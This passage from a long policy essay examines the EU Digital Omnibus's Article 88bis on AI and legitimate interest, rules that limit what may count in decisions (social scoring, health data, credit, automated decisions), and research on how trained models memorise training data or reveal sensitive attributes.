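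Trade associations used the delay to press for the article. In a September letter, IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), they said that a recital would not give businesses certainty and might be interpreted differently in different countries. That month the Irish government, which had taken over the Council's presidency, drafted a new Article 88bis. On 7 October ambassadors failed to agree, but on 21 October they adopted a negotiating position that included the article. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, identifies the agreed text as document 14756/26.

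Like Article 88c, Article 88bis names legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. KIberblick notes that the balancing test remains, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). It says that safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its lawful basis. Article 21 currently gives a general right to object only where the basis is a legitimate interest or a public task, so this could extend the right.

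In another respect, the Council offers people less than the Commission, which gave them an unconditional right to object. Under Article 21, people normally have to give reasons connected with their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds. A patient who simply dislikes the idea of training AI on a recording would have had a clear right to object under the Commission's version, but might not under the Council's.

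The definition of scientific research also came up again. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November, welcomes progress in the Council's version but asks for more changes. The association of research organisations wants the definition to depend on the nature and methods of the work, not on its expected contribution to innovation. That would protect basic research and attempts to reproduce earlier results. It would also make it harder for a company to present ordinary product development as research merely because the product is new.

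### Sensitive data left in a model

The Council's negotiations left a narrow exception for special-category data in place. According to KIberblick, it covers only incidental, residual data, not data that developers collect deliberately. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that isn't technically possible, prevent them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

Recital 33 of the June draft had more demanding wording. A controller that could not remove leftover sensitive data was to keep them from being used to infer outputs, which could mean something quite different from keeping them out of outputs. For example, a language model's training data might include a forum post in which a woman called Anna describes her depression. A filter can keep the fact that Anna was depressed out of the model's outputs. But training on the post also adjusted the model's parameters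 slightly, which helped it associate certain ways of writing with depression. When an employer later uses the model to assess an applicant's letter, Anna's post slightly influences the answer without appearing in it.

Read literally, the recital would forbid that contribution. It would be the part of the Omnibus closest to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's idea of limiting what people may do with the knowledge in a model. It would also be extremely hard to obey, because removing one post's influence generally means retraining the model, and the rule applies precisely when removal is too difficult. A developer would probably argue that the recital covers only data that can still be recovered from the model. KIberblick's account of the October text confirms the duty to keep sensitive data out of outputs but does not mention the wider bar on inference, so it is weak evidence that the wider wording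 survived. Even if that wording did survive, a recital only helps to interpret the articles and cannot create a duty of its own.

### Objections and the Council's answer

noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation led by the lawyer Max Schrems, attacked the agreed text two days after the vote. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls Article 88bis a "digital expropriation". It reads the article as assuming automatically that a company's interest outweighs everyone else's whenever it processes data in the context of AI. The permission would cover chats and posts from decades ago, and people who had never been customers of an AI company. In noyb's view, the references to the right to object and to organisational measures add nothing, because those duties apply anyway. noyb also expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data.

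noyb is right that the article covers much more than training. Because it includes the operation of AI, the employer could cite it when running the depression model on interviews. But noyb's claim that companies would win automatically is hard to reconcile with an article that refers to Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balance. The employer would still have to show that it needed the health test and that its interest outweighed the applicant's. It would also still face the compatibility test, the rules on health data and the AI Act's ban. noyb's more convincing worry is about emphasis. If the law singles out AI as a legitimate interest, companies will treat the balance as a formality, and an authority with few staff may not challenge them.

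EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* had warned in the spring that "dangerous risks remain" despite the Council's early deletions. This proved partly right, since an article on AI and a definition of research both came back. Teachers' unions raised a more specific problem in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), which objects that Article 88bis would let technology companies train on the data of students and educators. A pupil whose school requires a learning platform cannot easily go elsewhere, which counts against reuse under the compatibility test but is easy to overlook in a general rule about AI.

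Opposition extends beyond campaigners. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector, 64% of whom opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry in one country, but the result is notable because the reform is supposed to simplify these professionals' work. White reports that Moerel, who once wanted to abolish purpose limitation as a separate test, also thinks the Commission's AI amendments "miss the mark".

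The Council's public answer has been general. Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Her colleague Thomas Byrne stressed lower compliance costs and competitiveness. Neither statement addresses noyb's objection that the article gives AI a privileged position. The Council could give a better answer by pointing out that the text keeps the balancing test and the existing definition of personal data. It could strengthen that answer by stating in Article 88bis that the compatibility test continues to apply.

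There is also some doubt about whether new legislation is the right remedy. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, argues that the way authorities implement the GDPR, rather than the regulation itself, holds back innovation. The United Kingdom had broadly the same law as the EU, and its regulator quickly decided that Meta could train a generative model on users' public posts on the basis of legitimate interests. In the EU, the EDPB took months to issue an opinion that national authorities then had to interpret. If Arnal is right, faster and more consistent decisions would remove much of the uncertainty without any change to purpose limitation.

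### The negotiations in Parliament

The Council's position is not yet law. Negotiations on a final text can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by early December 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in October.

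Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, which noyb graded in its *Ranking* (2026). Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 of the centre-right European People's Party's amendments as weakening privacy. Because noyb is a campaign group, its grades are better evidence of how divided Parliament is than of what the amendments would do. On 19 November, a year after the Commission's proposal, a broad coalition asked legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

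### The British list of compatible purposes

The United Kingdom has relaxed purpose limitation more directly. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps a compatibility test with factors much like the GDPR's, but adds a list of purposes that always count as compatible. These include public security, responding to emergencies, detecting crime, protecting vulnerable people, collecting tax and complying with a legal obligation. Ministers can add to the list by regulations, which Parliament must approve. A controller that originally relied on consent must generally ask for it again, unless it cannot reasonably be expected to.

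Training AI is not on the list, so a British hospital that wanted to turn treatment recordings into a commercial product would have to pass the ordinary test or show that its project was research. Scientific research, as the Act defines it, can include commercial work. As in the EU, much therefore depends on how strictly regulators and courts interpret the term.

The British list relies little on the claim that the value of data becomes clear late, because most of its purposes are familiar tasks of the state. Controllers do not have to balance interests case by case, because legislators have done so in advance and in public. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want to use lists in a similar way to restrict models. A list can loosen or tighten the rules, depending on who writes it and how easily they can change it. If British ministers added AI development to the list, they would remove the compatibility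 test for it altogether, which Article 88bis does not do.

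## The view that the law should govern decisions instead of data flows

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, the EU reforms and the British list all regulate what people do with data or with models made from it. Another view is that the law should regulate the decision about the applicant. If health should not determine who gets a job, the law can forbid employers to base the decision on it, however they found out about it. Walzer's argument for separate spheres is about how a society should distribute jobs, loans and medical care, so on this view the law that fits it is one that limits what may count in a decision. Where a model came from, and whether its parameters are personal data, would then matter much less.

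### Connections between spheres

One argument for this view is that machine learning routinely crosses the boundaries between spheres. Rémy Demichelis (2022), in *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil*, points out that engineers build these systems to find patterns, especially ones that people have missed. The method does not favour patterns within one sphere over patterns that link two.

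Demichelis treats each criterion in a model as one of Walzer's goods. If playing video games lowers someone's credit score, a fact about leisure helps determine their access to money. The technology director of a Chinese scoring company once said that someone who played for ten hours a day would be considered idle, although Demichelis says it is unclear whether the company used such data. In Canada, the insurer Manulife gives some customers an Apple Watch and rewards exercise and medical check-ups with gift cards and hotel discounts. Manulife does not use the watch's data to set premiums, but Demichelis thinks that it or another insurer could do so next.

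A decision can be unjust even when the prediction behind it is accurate. Demichelis imagines a candidate who loses a job to a less accomplished rival because the rival eats more fruit and vegetables, and studies link a healthy diet to better performance. Ignoring such a correlation can also protect freedom, because it may give a prisoner who seeks early release, or an average student trying to keep a scholarship, the chance to prove a prediction wrong.

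Demichelis goes too far in claiming that machine learning denies the autonomy of spheres "from the very beginning". A model finds patterns only in the data someone supplied and predicts only the outcome someone chose. Demichelis accepts that engineers can stop a model from drawing some correlations.

Demichelis also concedes that science advances by connecting domains that seemed separate, as James Clerk Maxwell did when he joined electricity to magnetism. A model that links speech to depression makes a similar kind of connection, so for Demichelis the deep ethical problem of AI is also a problem of science. The article does not offer a rule for telling good connections from bad ones.

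Supporters of regulating decisions can argue that discovering a connection does not by itself give anyone anything or take anything away. Nobody gains or loses a job when the hospital learns that long pauses go with depression. On this view, the injustice begins only when an employer acts on the discovery. A law on decisions could therefore restrict the employer and leave both the depression study and the neurologist's Parkinson's study alone.

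### Power gained without breaking data protection law

Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, give a different reason to doubt that rules on data are enough. A narrow focus on privacy can make it easier for large technology companies to move into health, education, farming and public administration, which they have often done while complying with data protection law. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Google and Apple developed a privacy-friendly system for tracing contacts by phone, which gave both companies a role in public health.

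Van den Hoven and Nissenbaum studied how information moves between spheres, whereas Stevens and colleagues study how companies use an advantage in one sphere to gain influence in another. They accept that the companies may have earned their lead in digital products and expertise. They consider it illegitimate to turn that lead into influence over schools or hospitals, where the companies may lack the relevant expertise and are not accountable in the way public bodies are. Hospitals and schools share responsibility, since they often seek out the companies' help. It is debatable whether "the digital" is a sphere in the same sense as medicine, and Stevens and colleagues defend the idea mainly as a useful way to see the problem.

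Their argument shows that obeying data protection law does not keep spheres separate, but it gives less support to a law on decisions about individuals. They summarise work by Sharon and Raphaël Gellert on three risks that recent EU proposals do not address: the public sector gets too little in return, technology firms reshape whole sectors to suit themselves, and basic services come to depend on those firms. A rule on what may count in a decision would not address these risks either, because a company can influence how pupils learn without deciding for or against any particular pupil. The remedy probably lies elsewhere, for instance in the terms on which schools and hospitals buy software.

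### The ban on social scoring

The EU rule closest to Walzer's principle is Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, which bans certain kinds of "social scoring". According to FARI's *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*, the Act does not regulate scoring as a whole, and legislators debated this ban relatively little. It applies to selling a system as well as using it, so an authority can act before anyone receives a score. The system must meet all of these conditions:

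1. It evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time".
2. It does so from their social behaviour, or from personal characteristics that someone knows, infers or predicts.
3. The score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment, and that treatment either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

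The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret most of this broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include health, income and type of car. Unfavourable treatment need not cause any particular harm, so singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough. The score may come from a different organisation and need not be the only reason for the treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important role.

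The condition about time is narrower. The Commission takes it to suggest that a single rating based on data about one specific situation is not enough. The Commission adds that authorities should consider all the circumstances, so that nobody can use the condition to get around the ban.

Several of the Commission's examples fit Walzer's argument. An insurer obtains spending data from a bank and uses it to price life insurance. A public labour agency scores unemployed people to decide who gets support, using marital status, chronic illness and addiction as well as age and education. The ban covers both practices. But an insurer may raise a driver's premium because an in-car device records speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. A lender may score customers on their income and debts if it complies with consumer law.

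The guidelines differ from Walzer in their test for whether two contexts are related. The test is mostly whether the data are relevant to a legitimate purpose, and laws that specify which data are relevant carry great weight. In one example, the Commission accepts the use of data about people's behaviour in refugee camps for decisions about resettlement or employment, if the authorities follow migration law. Walzer's readers might well object that conduct in a camp should not decide who gets work. The test also does little to limit reuse if data count as relevant whenever they help to predict something. Demichelis's healthy diet would then be relevant to hiring if a study showed that it predicted performance.

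A company under investigation must itself show that its scoring is legitimate, including that it used only data related to the context of the score. This helps people who cannot see how a system works. However, the European Commission's notice accompanying its guidelines, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice.

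### Health data and consumer credit

The European Health Data Space combines limits on access to data with limits on decisions. Its rules on secondary use will apply to most health data from March 2029 and to genomic and some other data from 2031, according to Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*. Anyone who wants data through the scheme must apply to a national authority called a health data access body.

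The European Union's regulation lets these bodies grant access for six purposes: public and occupational health, policymaking, official statistics, education, scientific research and the improvement of care. Only public bodies can get access for the first three. The regulation lists training algorithms as an example of research. The research must contribute to public health or to safe, high-quality care, and must aim to benefit patients, health professionals or other users.

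Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) conclude in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* that training a model is not a sufficient purpose in itself. Their non-binding guideline comes from staff of health bodies in five EU countries. A commercial developer may qualify but must show a genuine research method, for example with a study protocol or ethics approval. A company that applied to build a hiring tool from psychiatric records should not get a permit.

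Article 54 bans using the data to make decisions detrimental to people based on their health data. It also bans using the data for decisions about job offers, for setting worse insurance or credit terms, for marketing, and for developing harmful products. Andacheh and colleagues report the Commission's view that the ban on detrimental decisions is broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, because it also covers decisions that humans make.

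It is less clear whether these bans reach a model trained on the data. Suppose a company obtains a permit, trains a depression model as part of genuine research, and sells it to an employer. If the company intended the sale from the start, it processed the patients' data for decisions about job offers, and the access body can fine it. If the company decided to sell only afterwards, the case is much harder. The employer processes an applicant's voice, which did not come through the scheme. The ban on detrimental decisions concerns decisions about people "based on their electronic health data", which in this scheme means the patients' data. The ban on decisions about job offers refers to "the health data obtained" without specifying whose data, so a lawyer could argue for a wider reading. But this ban, too, covers only the use of data obtained through the scheme. Neither the list of purposes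 nor the list of bans regulates what the owner of a finished model may do with it once the model holds no health data.

The ban on developing harmful products may fill part of the gap. Andacheh and colleagues want access bodies to consider foreseeable later uses, including whether a corporate group could apply what it learns from the data to a harmful product. But the regulation's examples are goods such as tobacco, alcohol and weapons, so the ban would cover a hiring tool only if a court accepted that it also "may harm individuals". The bans cover only data obtained through the scheme, so a hospital that trained a model on its own recordings would fall outside them.

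Lending offers a simpler example. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances to judge whether a consumer can repay. The European Commission notes that the directive also forbids lenders to include special-category data in this assessment or to obtain information from social networks. A lender therefore may not assess an applicant on a diagnosis or on holiday photographs from a social network, even if these would help predict repayment.

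This directive follows the logic of separate spheres more closely than purpose limitation does. A lender may not consider a diagnosis, even if the borrower consents or the lender rewrites its privacy notice. The rule mainly lists what lenders may consider, so a lender who wants to use a new kind of data must explain why it concerns the borrower's finances. But bank statements include payments to therapists and pharmacies, so a model that analyses expenses in enough detail may still detect signs of illness.

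### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies in every sphere, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A decision that uses health data or other special-category data also requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. When relying on a contract or consent, the controller must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

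In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, there would have been a gap in protection, because the lender seldom knows how the agency arrived at the score, and the agency would not have had to explain an automated decision to the borrower.

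*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

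These judgments make scores easier to discover and challenge, but Article 22 mostly regulates how someone reaches a decision, not which facts may count. It does not cover a recruiter who reads an applicant's medical file and rejects the applicant without automation. Human involvement could also be relevant to whether a software-generated score falls under Article 22 or the AI Act's rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have made the contract exception easier to use by allowing automation even where a person could have made the decision.

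In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a rule aimed more directly at what a controller concludes about people. It would cover high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using one, a controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

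The proposal separates accuracy from acceptability, two questions that Article 5(1)(c) tends to blur. An employer with a perfectly accurate test for depression would still have to explain why depression should count in hiring. But Wachter and Mittelstadt do not resolve the disagreement about where spheres begin and end. A regulator or court would have to decide what is acceptable, and reasonable people would disagree about cases like the surgeon with a history of depression.

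### The employer's depression score

Suppose the employer records one interview with each applicant, runs the hospital's model on the recording, and rejects anyone who scores above 0.6, including the applicant who scored 0.70.

The ban on social scoring may not cover the employer's conduct. The employer inferred a personal characteristic and treated the applicant unfavourably because of it, but it can argue that one short recording is not an evaluation over a period of time. This defence would fail if the employer instead scored its staff's telephone calls for a year. The labour agency in the Commission's example also interviewed people, but it added data from other parts of their lives.

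The applicant would also struggle to meet the condition about unrelated contexts, because the applicant's voice comes from a job interview and the employer uses it to decide about a job. Only the patients' recordings come from medicine, and the guidelines describe this condition in terms of data about the people being scored. Even the AI Act's closest approach to Walzer therefore depends partly on where data came from. The applicant would have a better argument that the treatment is unjustified, since pausing in an interview is not misconduct. That argument avoids the problem of context, but the applicant would still have to meet the time requirement.

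Article 22 fits the employer's procedure well, because software rejects the applicant automatically and losing a job opportunity is a significant effect. The score is probably health data, so the employer would need either a special law or explicit consent, which applicants can hardly give freely. If a software company calculated the scores and recruiters nearly always followed them, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the company's scoring would itself count as the decision. The applicant could also ask for an explanation and might learn that shorter pauses would have brought the score below 0.6.

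But the employer could change the procedure. If a recruiter listened to each interview, considered references and treated the score as one factor among several, Article 22 might no longer apply, though depression could still be the reason a candidate was rejected. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would be harder to avoid in this way, because the employer would have to justify the inference itself.

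An older law, the EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000, may help the applicant more. It forbids discrimination in hiring on grounds including disability, and the Court of Justice has accepted that a long-lasting illness can count as a disability if it hinders a person's working life. The directive applies whether a person or software makes the decision, and wherever the information came from. An applicant with severe and lasting depression could rely on it, but someone with brief or mild depression might not be able to. Someone whom the model wrongly labelled depressed would have to persuade a court that the directive covers mistaken beliefs about disability.

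### Correlated data and unlisted decisions

The main objection to regulating decisions is that a forbidden criterion can return through data that correlate with it. Suppose a court forbids the employer to use the depression score. The employer trains a new model on recordings of its own staff to predict who will resign within a year, using the same measurements of pauses ($x_1$) and pitch ($x_2$). If training happens to settle on weights exactly half as large as before, the two models compare as follows, leaving out the constants:

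$$\text{depression: } 0.9x_1 - 0.7x_2 \qquad \text{resignation: } 0.45x_1 - 0.35x_2$$

Every applicant's new sum is half the old one, so the new model ranks the applicants in the same order. Its output is about resignation, and nobody at the company sees a diagnosis. Real models would not match so closely, but they can often recover information that a developer has removed. Deleting the pauses from the data might not help if another measurement, such as speaking speed, correlates with them.

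Supporters can reply that the law should examine a criterion's effect as well as its name. EU equality law already does this by prohibiting indirect discrimination. According to Andacheh and colleagues, this occurs when an apparently neutral criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The employer's resignation model could fall under this rule even if nobody intended it to detect depression. The employer would then have to show that the model serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

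This reply is sound in principle but hard to apply. To show that the model disadvantages people with depression, someone must know which applicants have it, and the employer is not supposed to collect that information. An authority could test the model on volunteers who agreed to disclose their diagnoses, but it would first need a reason to investigate. Some criteria that correlate with depression are also legitimate. A job that involves speaking live on the radio requires fluency, even though selecting for it may disadvantage some people with depression.

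The second part of the objection is that prohibitions cover only the decisions legislators have listed. The consumer credit rule does not apply to a landlord who chooses between tenants. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education but not insurance. Each new use of a model could therefore require a new law, and companies will find uses faster than legislators can ban them.

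Legislators can answer this by adding general clauses to their lists. The Health Data Space's ban on decisions about jobs, insurance and credit also covers "any other decisions" that discriminate against people based on the data, and the AI Act bans unjustified treatment without naming a sector. General clauses cover more cases, but companies and applicants cannot easily tell in advance what these clauses forbid. Specific lists also have an advantage under Walzer's theory, because different things should count when hiring a surgeon, renting out a flat or granting a loan.

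However, no list of forbidden criteria would satisfy the patients. Suppose a company used the depression model to choose which customers saw advertisements for a meditation app, and a legislature decided that this was fair. Patients who had volunteered their recordings only for medical research could still object that nobody had asked them, but a law on decisions would give them no legal way to act on that objection.

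## What trained models retain and infer

The patients could have objected earlier if the hospital had known, when it recorded them, everything a model trained on their voices could later be used for. They would not have needed to object if engineers could have built a model that detected depression for doctors and was useless for anything else. Researchers have tested both possibilities in laboratory experiments, which concern three things that are easy to confuse. A model may memorise a patient's recording, it may contain a general pattern that a new owner can apply to a new task, and its user may infer an illness in someone who was never in the training data. The hiring tool relies on a general pattern and an inference, and would work just as well if the model had not memorised any patient's recording.

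### Memorised training examples

Early research on memorisation looked for passages of training text that a language model repeated word for word. According to the summary in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), larger models repeated more, and so did models whose training data contained the same passage many times. Counting only exact repetition missed passages that a model reproduced approximately.

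Other researchers measure whether an outsider can tell that a particular record was in the training data, which is a weaker test than whether the record can be recovered. Being able to tell can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on voice recordings of psychiatric patients, anyone who can tell that a person's voice was in the training data learns that the person was a psychiatric patient.

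*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured this kind of leak using chest X-rays of 15,000 patients from each of two public collections. Askari and Golnari used existing image models to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then trained small diagnostic models on those numbers. For each model design, they trained 200 copies, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. They could then compare the scores a patient's X-ray received from copies trained on it with the scores it received from the other copies.

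The measure here is the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On one collection, with image features from a model specialised in radiology, the AUC for detecting training records was 0.694 for the simplest diagnostic model and 0.907 for a larger model that had gone through the data 30 times. With the larger model, 59.6% of patients had at least one X-ray that was very easy to detect (an AUC of 0.9 or more), compared with 1.4% with the simplest model.

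The larger model was no better at diagnosing new patients. When Askari and Golnari stopped its training after five passes, its leak shrank to the simple model's level, and it diagnosed patients about as well as before. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce this risk with little loss of diagnostic accuracy. The patients most at risk were those with unusual findings or with X-rays unlike other people's.

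These figures do not show that anyone could reconstruct an X-ray. Askari and Golnari had 200 comparison models and knew exactly whose data each was trained on, which an outsider normally would not. They also tested small models built on fixed image features, so results may differ for a large model trained from start to finish on patients' data.

### Overlearning

A model that memorises less can still be put to a new use, because it retains the general patterns the developer wanted it to learn. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) showed that models also learn patterns that nobody wanted. Song and Shmatikov use the term "overlearning" for when a model trained for a simple task also learns to recognise sensitive attributes unrelated to that task.

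The small depression formula calculates a probability directly from two measurements. Larger models work in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, until the last layer gives the answer. Engineers call the numbers in between the model's representation of the input. A model that scores voices for depression might have numbers in its middle layers that vary with the speaker's accent, even though its only output is the depression score.

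Song and Shmatikov trained models on seven datasets. In six, the sensitive attribute had only a weak statistical connection with the task; they could not measure the connection in the seventh. They then trained a second model to predict the attribute from the first model's last internal representation, without access to the original photograph, text or record.

| Data | Task of the original model | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy of guessing the commonest answer | Accuracy from the representation |
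|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Whether an index of mortality risk is above zero | Age, in nine ranges | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Photographs of places | Indoors or outdoors | Which of 365 types of place | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Tweets | Author's age | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
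| Yelp reviews | Score from 1 to 5 | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Faces in photo albums | Who the person is | Whether two faces come from one photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% |

Many of these accuracies are too low to rely on for any one person. But when a model's only task was to tell men from women, the numbers it produced were enough to identify the right person out of 500 a third of the time.

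In one variation of their experiment, Song and Shmatikov trained gender models on faces of a single race, then tried to use them to infer the race of people from four racial groups. They succeeded about 61% to 62% of the time, almost as often as with the model trained on all four groups. A developer who inspected the training data would have found no variation in race, and so no reason to expect the model to reveal it.

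**Repurposing with little data.** In the same paper, Song and Shmatikov tested how much new data someone needs to repurpose a model for the sensitive task. They trained each existing model further on a set between 2% and 10% as large as the original dataset, and compared it with a model trained from scratch on the same small set. With 4% as much data, the repurposed gender model was 15.1 percentage points better at recognising individuals. With 2%, the repurposed Twitter model was 13.0 points better at recognising authors.

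Song and Shmatikov's results for medical records don't support their claim that repurposed models always did better than models trained from scratch. The difference there ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.4. They also report only the difference and not the accuracy reached, so a model that gained 15 points may still be too inaccurate to use. Still, the advantage was largest for some of the images and text, and voice recordings are probably more like these than like a table of yes-or-no medical facts.

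Song and Shmatikov also tried to stop models from learning the sensitive attribute, an approach they call censoring. One method trains the model against a second model that predicts the attribute from the representation. The other penalises the model for keeping information about the attribute and the input in general.

Censoring with the opponent worked badly on tweets. It lowered the model's accuracy at its intended task, estimating age, from 76.2% to 58.0%, but lowered the accuracy of recognising authors only from 38.5% to 34.3%. Song and Shmatikov could also partly undo the censoring afterwards. On the UTKFace faces, censoring had reduced the accuracy of inferring race to 53.3%, and they raised it to 59.4%.

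"Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes" concludes that censoring cannot suppress what a model has learned beyond its task, which is too strong for at least one of the paper's datasets. On photographs of places, the penalty method reduced accuracy at recognizing the type of place to 2.3%, close to guessing, while accuracy at telling indoors from outdoors fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. Undoing the censoring raised accuracy on the type of place only to 3.1%.

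Someone who repurposes a model can start from any of its layers, so Song and Shmatikov censored each layer in turn on the FaceScrub faces. Censoring the late layers barely affected the gender task, but left a repurposed model with an advantage of up to about 7 points. Strong censoring of the early layers removed the advantage, but lowered accuracy on the gender task by 20 to 45 points. A milder setting on the first layer lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points and left almost no advantage. The developer could therefore prevent repurposing in this case, but had to tune the censoring carefully and know which misuse to prevent.

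The main weakness of censoring is that the developer must list the attributes to remove in advance and have training examples in which they vary. A hospital might think to remove information about sex and ethnicity from its depression model, but not information about early Parkinson's disease. It also cannot remove information about depression, because the model's purpose is to detect it.

Song and Shmatikov concluded that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks, because there may be no set of features that reveals a face's gender but not its race. If so, nobody can determine everything a model has learned, so nobody can disclose it or obtain consent to it. In their words, "Learning per se thus cannot be a regulated 'purpose' of data collection." They advise regulators to focus on how people use models, much as supporters of a law governing decisions do.

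Their evidence supports the claim that a developer cannot list everything a model could do, but the developer may still be able to specify what people are allowed to do with it. A limit on uses, such as the one Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose, doesn't require a full inventory of what the model has learned.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) found much the same effect in the language model Qwen. The experiment used comments by 300 invented authors and looked only at the model's internal values, not at the text. A sample of less than 0.2% of those values was enough to estimate an author's age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the middle age. Estimates of sex, relationship status and education level also beat guessing. Because the authors were invented, results for real people's comments might be weaker or stronger.

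### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that a model can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The researchers trained models on images labelled with patients' self-reported race and tested them on other patients, often from other hospitals. The models' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

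Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation of how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The image models could still predict race when the team filtered the images until its radiologists could not tell that they were X-rays, or when it covered any single part of the picture. The team could not identify the feature that the models relied on.

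These models were trained to predict race, so the results show what an image contains, not what a diagnostic model learns by accident. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the research, included a test closer to overlearning. The team trained a model to detect disease in chest X-rays, kept every layer except the last unchanged, and trained a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. A model trained to recognise X-rays of the same patient reached 0.83.

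Later research has extended the finding to some other types of data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn race or ethnicity from the values of vital signs alone. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, however, models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well and did not carry over reliably to other institutions. They seemed to infer race indirectly, from characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples.

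A model that could reveal race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that models appear to do so, but they based this on other researchers' findings that diagnostic models perform worse for some groups. Their own study established no new disparity. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) interprets earlier chest X-ray evidence as showing that models trained to diagnose a single disease use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) objects that previous audits detected demographic information in medical models without checking whether the diagnosis depended on it. That distinction is crucial for a hospital worried about biased diagnoses, but it matters less for repurposing, since a new owner can train a new final layer to use information that the old one did not.

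Askari and Golnari also tried to remove demographic information from current medical image models. Their method was designed to prevent any linear formula (a weighted sum of numbers) from predicting an attribute. In the radiology model, a linear formula's AUC for race fell from 0.80 to 0.54, close to guessing. But a more flexible model still identified sex with an AUC of 0.994, down from 0.998.

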